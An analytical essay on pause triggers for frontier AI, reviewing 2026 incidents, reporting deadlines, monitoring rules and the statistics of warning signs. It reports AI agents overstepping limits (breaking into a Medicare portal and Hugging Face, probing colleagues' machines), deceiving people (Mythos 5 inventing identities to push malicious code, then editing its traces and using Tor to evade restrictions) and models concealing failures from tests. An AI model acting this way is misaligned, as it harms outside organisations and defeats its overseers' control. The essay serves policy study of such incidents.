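California and New York both began with wider definitions of an incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that the bill's sponsors made to satisfy opponents, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's legislature first passed a version covering certain events that only gave evidence of an increased risk of critical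 harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. That version, reproduced by CounselStack, also barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature later repealed the whole article and replaced it with the present one.

The narrower definitions are easier to apply, because a death is harder to dispute than an increase in risk. But they require reporting only late in the chain of events from compute to catastrophe, so a government that used them as pause triggers would usually not act until people had died.

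### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it, as part of an internal test, to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent bypassed the restriction, read internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

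The breach would have triggered the example rule that day, since the agent had entered without permission and read non-public files, but nobody noticed at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

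| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery by OpenAI | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| From the email to the portal going offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told Australia it had spent the month after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

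If the deadlines had run from 11 August, OpenAI would have missed the European limit for a serious cybersecurity breach by 25 days, New York's by 27 and California's by 15. But the breach probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in either state, because it injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, and the reports describe an agent getting past the Australian government's controls, not deceiving OpenAI. The first version of New York's law might have covered the breach if it was good enough evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

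A shorter deadline also would not have shortened the first 54 days, because all these time limits start only when the company knows of or suspects an incident. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, 23 days after the Medicare breach. A company that had detected the breach within a week could have stopped internet-connected runs in time to prevent the second one, provided the pause covered both kinds of test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when the attack on Hugging Face led it to review its old runs.

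Once the breach was public, nobody denied that it had happened, which is an advantage over a test score, but people disagreed about how bad it was. Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable", his deputy Richard Marles called its impact "relatively minor", and Services Australia had rated it "low". Both views are defensible. The damage was small because the statistics involved were harmless, but the agent's behaviour was more worrying because it had met a clear refusal and found a way past it. For a pause trigger, what an incident reveals about the model seems a better measure than the damage, since a pause can't undo the damage and is meant to prevent the next incident.

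The facts also took time to establish. Marles said the agent's contacts with three other government bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared to have been normal. Information Age later reported, citing documents tabled in parliament two months after he spoke, that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute. This detail would have determined whether those contacts triggered a rule covering attempted break-ins.

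### Misuse, and how much the model contributed

People can also dispute whether the AI made much difference in a case of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against roughly thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

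Some security researchers were sceptical, partly because Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check. Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes overstated what it had found or made up login details, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic's estimate may still be accurate, but Anthropic also held nearly all the evidence.

Even an accurate figure for the model's share of the work wouldn't show how much harm it caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group broke into four organisations with the model's help and would have broken into three without it. The model did 85% of the work but added only a quarter of the break-ins. If the group would have broken into none without it, the model added all four while doing the same share of the work. Nobody can observe what the attackers would have achieved without the model, so a trigger that depends on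 its contribution will lead to the same kind of argument as a capability test.

The wording of a rule can make this worse. Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If a campaign like this one caused a billion dollars of damage, a developer could argue that the attackers' four to six decisions amounted to meaningful human oversight. The European code avoids the problem by covering any serious breach that the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

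Anthropic responded by investigating for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It didn't stop training. It argued that defenders need the abilities the attackers had used, and that this was a reason to keep developing such models.

Cutting off access was the right first step, because pausing training does not stop people from misusing a model that already exists. But banning accounts stops only the attackers the company has caught. If the safeguards let one group through, others may be getting through unnoticed, so a rule could require the company to restrict the abused feature for everyone until testers have failed to repeat the misuse. The case for also pausing training depends on whether the next model will be much better at the same kind of attack and will rely on the same safeguards. If so, the company should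 strengthen them before it finishes that model, and a pause gives it time to do so.

In the Medicare case, by contrast, the agent was running inside OpenAI, so banning customers would have achieved nothing, but stopping the internal tests would have removed the danger at once. If the rule had been only "pause the model", staff would have had to work out whether to ban customers or stop the tests.

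Misuse reports can also improve the earlier calculation of how good safeguards need to be. Every confirmed campaign raises the known minimum number of people who seriously try to misuse a model, even if the true number stays unknown.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced the fastest incident trigger that a developer has described publicly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers (small programs that sort activity into safe and suspicious) examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators review the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards.

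OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. An alert suggesting that a model has violated a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the affected activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools after finding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

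The response time is therefore about an hour from the moment a concern surfaces, plus however long it takes to stop the run. In the Medicare case, detection alone took 54 days. According to Information Age's timeline, that breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, so a one-hour response could still have been too slow to prevent it. But it would have come more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

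The rule works quickly because staff pause when in doubt, whereas under most capability frameworks they could keep working while they argued. The pause also affects only one run or group of runs for a few hours. This is much less disruptive than halting a company's training, so staff have less reason to explain the alert away.

Reviewers will still see many false alerts. Suppose agents make a million runs a day and five of those cross a security boundary. A monitor that catches four of the five and wrongly flags one safe run in 10,000 will produce four real alerts and about a hundred false ones. People who have dismissed 25 false alerts for every real one may get used to dismissing them, and a half-hour deadline encourages quick answers. The fifth violation produces no alert, so the rule never applies to it.

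Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computation models use when they run). That is a substantial addition, and a company under pressure might be tempted to monitor less. OpenAI's own teams judge the alerts, and staff are "expected" but not required to pause. A system that automatically stopped the run when the 30 minutes were up would remove that discretion, but it would also interrupt work whenever the people on duty were slow to answer a false alert.

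### Incidents that nobody reports

All of these triggers depend on somebody finding the incident and admitting to it. Hopkins noted that hiding a failure at a refinery takes some dishonesty, but a company that keeps few logs and never reviews them can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

A pause rule gives companies more reason to avoid finding incidents. Suppose company A's agents break into 20 outside systems in a year and its monitors find 18 of the break-ins, while company B's agents break into 60 and its monitors find 12. A rule that pauses any company with more than 15 known break-ins would stop A and leave B running, although B's agents broke into three times as many systems. B's managers would also learn that better monitoring could lead to a pause.

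Reporting deadlines have the same weakness when they start at discovery, as California's does. New York's starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay the report by prolonging the investigation, but this doesn't help if nobody has looked for incidents. The European code goes further by committing companies to keep track of relevant information before anything happens, because records may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of an incident. Companies also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police and media reports. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to keep quiet.

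*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records laws, but they will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Secrecy may make companies more willing to report, but it also prevents rival developers and independent researchers from learning from a particular incident or seeing whether the company stopped anything afterwards.

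Victims may also want to keep an incident quiet. While Services Australia was investigating the Medicare breach, its head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. He may have had good reasons, since publicity can attract other attackers before the owner has repaired the system. But if both the developer and the victim want silence, only a third party is likely to make the incident public.

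That third party is often an employee. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern. If a whistleblower sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

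These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher outside the safety team who noticed a strange entry in a training log might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill. That is a serious gap if a developer hires outside firms for testing, because their staff may be the first to see an agent misbehave.

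Whistleblowers can report only what somebody has seen, so a trigger also needs independent detection. An auditor could check random samples of a company's agent logs for break-ins the company had missed. The auditor could also stage harmless violations without telling the monitoring team and count how many it caught. If the team caught 40 out of 50, its detection rate would be 80%, and 12 reported incidents would suggest a true number of about 15. At company B, the auditor would have found a detection rate of about 20%, so the 12 reported incidents would have suggested about 60, which was the true number.

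The pause rule could then have a second condition, under which agents lose internet access whenever the detection rate falls below 80%. Company B would have had to stop under this condition however few incidents it reported. The auditor would have to keep changing the staged violations, because a company could otherwise tune its monitors to recognise them and still miss real ones.

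## Irreversible harm, and whether smaller failures come first

Suppose that auditors caught every incident on the day it happened and companies reported them all honestly. An incident trigger could still fail, because it waits for something to go wrong, and some disasters happen only once. The case against relying on incidents runs as follows:

1. Nobody could undo some of the harms that AI might cause.
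2. For these harms, clear proof of the danger may arrive only with the harm or after it.
3. A trigger that needs clear proof would then fire too late to prevent them.
4. They include the worst harms, so such a trigger fails where it matters most.

The first premise is hard to deny. Nobody can call back an engineered virus once it is spreading, or recover model weights once thieves have copied them. The third step follows from the second. The fourth needs some care, because a single death is also irreversible and societies accept some deaths from cars and medicines. The argument therefore has force only when the harm is both permanent and very large.

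Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. If smaller failures of the same kind reliably come first, they can provide the proof while there is still time to act.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that proof of harm comes too late long predates frontier AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma of control, as Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Pausing on leading indicators therefore means acting with little knowledge of the harms, but waiting for lagging indicators makes stopping slower and more costly.

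A technology gets harder to control because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about environmental and safety regulation, describes how groups form that have an interest in keeping a technology in use. For example, a hospital that relies on an AI model for scheduling would object to a sudden shutdown.

The article also finds that the record of the past forty years is better than the dilemma suggests. For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards. But the article counts such late control as a success only if the damage involves no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible. Collingridge's dilemma by itself therefore implies that control will be late and expensive, but late control is useless only if the harm is irreversible.

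Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open, for instance by preferring many small installations to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. A handful of companies now train frontier models in giant data centres, which is close to the arrangement he warned against. This concentration would make a pause easier in one way, because a government would have few companies to stop.

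### Waiting in order to learn

Economists have worked out more exactly when irreversibility is a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between preserving land and developing it. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. If people will learn more about the land's value before then, preserving it has an extra benefit that a simple comparison of expected gains leaves out. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines that benefit as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

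A two-period example with invented numbers shows how this works for AI. A company gains 10 units of benefit in each period that it continues developing a model. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and if it is, continuing in the first period causes a permanent catastrophe in the second, with a loss of 150 units. If the company pauses for the first period, it gives up 10 units but learns whether the model is dangerous before it decides again.

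| Choice now | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 4 |
| Stop for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, learn, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 9 |

If a company considered only continuing or stopping for good, it would continue, because continuing is worth 4 and stopping is worth 0. Pausing to learn is worth 9, and the difference of 5 between pausing and continuing is the quasi-option value.

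Suppose instead that the harm is reversible: the company can shut the model down at the first sign of trouble and repair the damage for 15 units. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 15) = 17.5, compared with 9 for pausing, so the company should continue and rely on an incident trigger.

The result assumes that what people learn does not depend on developing first, an assumption that Fisher and Hanemann (1989) call very important in *Option Value*. This is reasonable for wild land, because botanists can study a plant without ploughing up its habitat, but it is disputed for AI. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, reports the view that safety research goes better when researchers can experiment on more advanced models. People who hold this view would pause just before AI becomes dangerous, which requires knowing when that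 is.

Suppose the pause in the example settles the question only with probability r. If it doesn't, the company stays paused, because continuing in the second period alone would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6. Pausing is then worth 9r, which beats continuing only if r is above 4/9, or about 44%. So the argument supports a pause in which researchers have a good chance of learning something. During a pause they can study a finished model closely, but they may learn much less about a successor that doesn't exist yet.

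A pause can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter discusses people who want to postpone measures against global warming because the science is improving and money spent now can't be recovered. Warming continues while they wait, so both acting and waiting cause irreversible losses. A company that pauses may permanently lose its lead to a less careful rival, and patients may die before a delayed model helps to find a treatment. Hardware also keeps improving during a pause, and Astral Codex Ten warns that progress could therefore come in one jump when the pause ends.

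The extra value of waiting may be modest, too. In Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical case of a wild relative of maize in Mexico, future development was worth an expected $3.1 billion and preservation $0.76 billion, and the option to wait added $0.33 billion. A study of Costa Rican forests, described in the OECD chapter, found that this kind of value mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. For AI, the likelihood and size of the catastrophe will probably matter more than Arrow and Fisher's refinement. But Arrow and Fisher do show that "continue or stop for good" is the wrong comparison when a temporary pause is possible.

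### Whether minor accidents predict major ones

The best-known evidence that small failures come first is from industrial safety. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for each major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 no-injury incidents. Safety managers draw this as a pyramid with the no-injury incidents at the bottom. Many also believe that small and large accidents have the same causes, so reducing the small ones will prevent the large ones.

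Critics dispute both ideas. Yorio and Moore (2018) explain in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his ratio, and that a study in healthcare found no fixed ratio. Manuele, a critic they discuss, argues that deaths and severe injuries often occur without warning from lesser events. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Taubitz, who was global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s. He and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed people were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains, but the triangle made it hard to convince senior managers of this. Executives at Texas City made a similar mistake when they were reassured by falling injury rates.

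Better data partly support Heinrich. Yorio and Moore studied more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that a mine with more minor incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The more serious the incidents, the more they raised that probability, but whether the results formed a triangle depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), a later study of 24,910 mines, found that each extra near miss raised the odds of a fatal event the following year by about 3%. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect, although they should be the most closely related to deaths.

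The 3% increase in the odds of a fatal event per near miss is real, but it is a weak basis for a pause. The mines had 413 mine-years with a fatal event. If every mine had been active for all twelve years, that would be about one in every 720 mine-years. Twenty extra near misses multiply the odds by 1.03^20, or about 1.8, which raises an average mine's annual risk to roughly one in 400. If an inspector closed every such mine for a year, only about one in 400 would otherwise have had a fatal event that year.

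The later study also found an effect in the other direction. Mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal event, controlling for hours worked. Conditions may have worsened, but it seems at least as likely that people were looking harder and reporting more. AI incident counts have the same problem. Reports multiplied in the summer of 2026 partly because the first ones led companies and testers to search their old records.

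### Learning from warning shots

In AI debates, a warning shot is a failure alarming enough to change what people do but short of the catastrophe itself. Industries where terrible accidents are unlikely have learned a great deal from such failures. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives nuclear power and civil aviation as examples. Both track many failures that hurt nobody. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero.

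These industries build several layers of protection, so that one layer can fail without a disaster. Suppose a plant has three layers, and each fails independently once in 100 demands. All three then fail together once in a million demands, and the first layer fails about 10,000 times for each disaster. That gives operators many more warnings per disaster than Heinrich's ratio. But if a single fault disables all three layers once in 10,000 demands, the first layer fails only about 100 times for each disaster. An AI company could have such a fault if it used copies of the same model to do the work, check it and monitor it.

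Experience is also useful only while it stays relevant. According to the article, people know least about such systems just after a significant innovation and learn more as they operate stable, standardised designs. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so much of what a company learns from one model's failures may not apply to the next.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about learning as we go. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic restrictions, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. Better-protected computer systems, for example, help against any attacker. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give people time to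 notice problems, and they worry that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

Resilience weakens the case against incident triggers, because it can make recoverable some harms that would otherwise be permanent. A power company with offline backups and spare transformers might survive an attack that would otherwise leave a region dark for a year. But resilience works only if society can survive the first large failure, and it doesn't show whether smaller failures will come first. The failures that AI agents have already had are better evidence on that question than the accident record of mines.

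### The July 2026 test runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

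In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. Agents also sent files with malicious code to real people, and one left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

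The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The episode was a near miss, since a less careful maintainer could have let the code through to everyone who used the project. A second testing organisation reported incidents on the same day, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that some attempts to compromise outside systems that month had succeeded.

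There are good reasons not to treat these figures as a forecast of ordinary use. Customers don't get the models with the classifiers turned off. In some runs AISI set the task up wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI also can't tell how far the agent knew its targets were real. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

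But the set-up doesn't explain everything. Some agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal in June had a much more ordinary job, researching public spending.

The strength of the near miss as evidence also depends on what a trigger is meant to prevent. It is weak evidence about customers' use of Mythos 5 with all its safeguards in place. It is much better evidence about developers' own research, where staff may run a model with tools and fewer filters, and about what could happen if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards. A trigger for internal use could reasonably fire on these runs even if a trigger for release did not.

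Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates are harder to use than the fact that the misbehaviour happened, because agents reused what others had left behind, so the ten runs with misbehaviour weren't independent. Even so, a rare behaviour would matter at scale. If normal safeguards and easier tasks cut Mythos 5's rate by a factor of 10,000, a million runs a day would still include about 20 with misbehaviour.

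### How little silence proves

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. This sounds reassuring, but a simple calculation shows how little it rules out. If a model fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)^n.

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

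p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure. The last column of the table shows how many failures a company would have at the highest rate compatible with the clean runs if its agents made a million runs a day.

| Independent runs without a failure | Highest rate still compatible | Failures in a million runs |
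|---|---|---|
| 44 | about 7% | about 70,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row treats the five models as one. If AISI ran each about nine times, any one of them could still have a failure rate of more than a quarter.

Runs that resemble each other are even weaker evidence. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and the model always does the same thing on the same task. The runs then provide only ten independent observations, and the failure rate on new tasks could be as high as 26%.

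The record for AI catastrophes covers only four years, from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to late 2026, and contains none. If each year were an independent trial with the same risk, that record would be compatible with an annual risk as high as just over 50%. Hardly anyone believes the risk was that high, but the reasons for doubting it come from what the models could do, which is a leading indicator. The years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence that the risk is low, particularly as later models are much more capable than the ones that produced most of the record.

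### Failures that a model conceals

More testing narrows the range only if a dangerous model fails visibly. A model that could recognise tests and understood that failures lead to a shutdown might behave well until a harmful attempt could succeed. Astral Codex Ten reports this as one reason some people want a total stop rather than a regulator, which such a model might fool.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has a 90% chance of being safe, a 5% chance of being dangerous and failing in 1% of runs, and a 5% chance of being dangerous and concealing it perfectly. After 300 clean runs, the probability of the first dangerous case drops to about 0.3%, while that of the second rises slightly, to 5.2%. The total chance of danger has fallen from 10% to 5.5%, and no number of further clean runs could take it below about 5.3%.

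But perfect concealment is a strong assumption. A company runs many copies of a model, and every copy would have to avoid revealing itself. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that a thousand copies all succeed is about 0.004%. The agent in AISI's test tried to hide its activity, but the attempt exposed it. It used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on GitHub, and the Tor traffic set off AISI's alarm.

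Models will probably go through a period when they are capable enough to attempt serious harm but too clumsy to hide it, and July 2026 appears to fall within that period. Warning shots are most useful then. People could still waste them by dismissing the one copy in a thousand that misbehaves as a glitch, or by training the model until the visible failures disappear without finding out why they happened.

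### How long the warnings last

That period could be short. Suppose a model's first visible attempts come when it has a quarter of the ability it needs to cause a catastrophe. If ability doubles every four months, people have eight months to respond. If AI agents speed up research so that ability doubles every two months, they have four months. Passing a law or agreeing on an industry standard can easily take longer than eight months.

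Even specialists can be slow to react. AISI admits that it allowed earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its agents began to misbehave on 25 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents started their attack on Hugging Face. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alarm going off, so the delay was in learning from earlier models.

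The kind of pause that follows a warning matters too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models the effects of different delays. Amodei had suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

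Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, and he describes the estimates for the waiting period as highly uncertain. But the comparison makes sense, because researchers who can't start a training run can still use the models they have to prepare a better one. A pause triggered by a near miss may add very little time if it stops only the next pretraining run.

### Harms that build up and harms that strike once

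Whether incidents come early enough to act on depends heavily on how the harm accumulates. Victims of voice-cloning fraud may lose their savings for good, but the total harm grows case by case, so a government that acts after the first thousand cases can prevent the next hundred thousand. Incident counts work well for this kind of harm, as they could have for leaks at a refinery, and a forecast adds fairly little.

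An engineered pandemic or an AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's control could cause irreversible harm, so an incident trigger has to respond to the failure of an earlier barrier. For example, a tester might get past a model's refusal, or an agent might try to spread malicious code. There may be only one such failure or none, so a rule that waits for a rising trend won't work. Seeing none is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, zero failures in n independent trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Without any failures to respond to, a decision to pause has to rely on capability tests and other leading indicators.

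Some harms build up quietly and then become hard to reverse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish the fleet can safely take and political pressure favours the most optimistic estimate. Catches can look healthy until the stock collapses. Growing dependence on AI agents could follow a similar course. A bank might hand over one more system to agents each month and fix the few small failures that occur, while the staff who could do the work by hand leave. By the time a serious failure justifies switching the agents off, the bank may be unable to operate without them. Counting failures would not detect this dependence, so a trigger would need another measure, such as how many days the bank could run with its agents turned off.

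## What set off the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or held back work on their models at least nine times in 2026, so people can now compare the arguments about triggers with real decisions. In the table, the stated harm is an AI system attacking or damaging somebody outside the company. A signal counts as lagging if a barrier had already failed, even if nobody outside the company was harmed.

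| Pause, and who decided on it | What stopped | What set it off | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, Anthropic, February to June | General release | Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public | Leading |
| Long-horizon model, OpenAI, before July | Staff access | Unwanted actions during internal use | Lagging |
| Hugging Face response, OpenAI, from 19 July | Cyber evaluations, then all research runs of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Lagging |
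| Cyber evaluations, Anthropic, from 23 July | External cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, riskier training environments | Models broke into three outside organisations | Lagging |
| Astra hold, OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Leading |
| Training pause, OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding | Mixed |
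| September pause, OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of frontier models | A model in training reached the internet | Lagging |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, reported 28 September | Public release planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Leading |
| Next base model, Anthropic, November to January | Start of pretraining | Anthropic had not yet met its own raised safety standards | Leading, but with no named indicator |

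The companies made all nine decisions themselves. OpenAI did tell the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had trained the long-horizon model to keep working on a single task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew staff access to the model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that when the model found a resource missing, it tried to log in to other machines running for the same employee and probed machines that belonged to colleagues. The site also reports that, on another occasion, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but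 the command timed out.

OpenAI built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and gave users more control before it restored limited access. That was several weeks before 20 July, so OpenAI had almost certainly caught and stopped one model probing its infrastructure before other models attacked Hugging Face on 11 July.

Those other models were in reinforcement learning and cyber evaluations. They worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) but could install software through a package server inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

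| Date | Event | Distance from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | 60 days before |
| 26 May | An agent uses the server to reach the internet | 46 days before |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server | 15 days before |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents crashes the server | 7 days before |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, and agents get back online and set up a new message board | 3 days before |
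| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping runs | 8 days after |

An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the server crash in July didn't know about the board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. They blocked one route, removed exposed passwords and keys, had the server rebuilt and let the cyber evaluations resume. In effect, OpenAI's condition for restarting was a working server, and nobody had to explain first why agents had been using it to talk to each other.

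Forbidden internet access is a lagging indicator of failed containment and a leading indicator of an attack on another company. A rule that stopped all similar runs on the first such access would have fired 46 days before the break-in, so OpenAI could have taken a month to respond and still been in time. The warning didn't reach the people who could have stopped the runs. It came early enough, and there is no sign that anyone explained it away, so neither of the usual complaints about triggers applies.

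OpenAI found more warnings when it went back through its training records. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and shared data with each other without permission. The test was also a risk because no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, so having many possibly unsolvable tasks gave them a reason to look for answers elsewhere.

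OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under the 30-minute rule, the team could have stopped the runs in about an hour. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI tuned the monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised in May and June.

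Once OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, it locked away the main model's weights and paused every frontier-model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

### A written threshold and a mixed pause

The hold on Astra is the only one of the nine pauses that clearly followed a published capability threshold. Sixteen months before the hold, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that models at the Critical level would need safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said its tests could not rule out that Astra was at that level in cybersecurity, and it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

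OpenAI confirmed the finding 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and used them to take control. Under a rule that required proof, work on Astra could have continued unchanged while OpenAI gathered this evidence.

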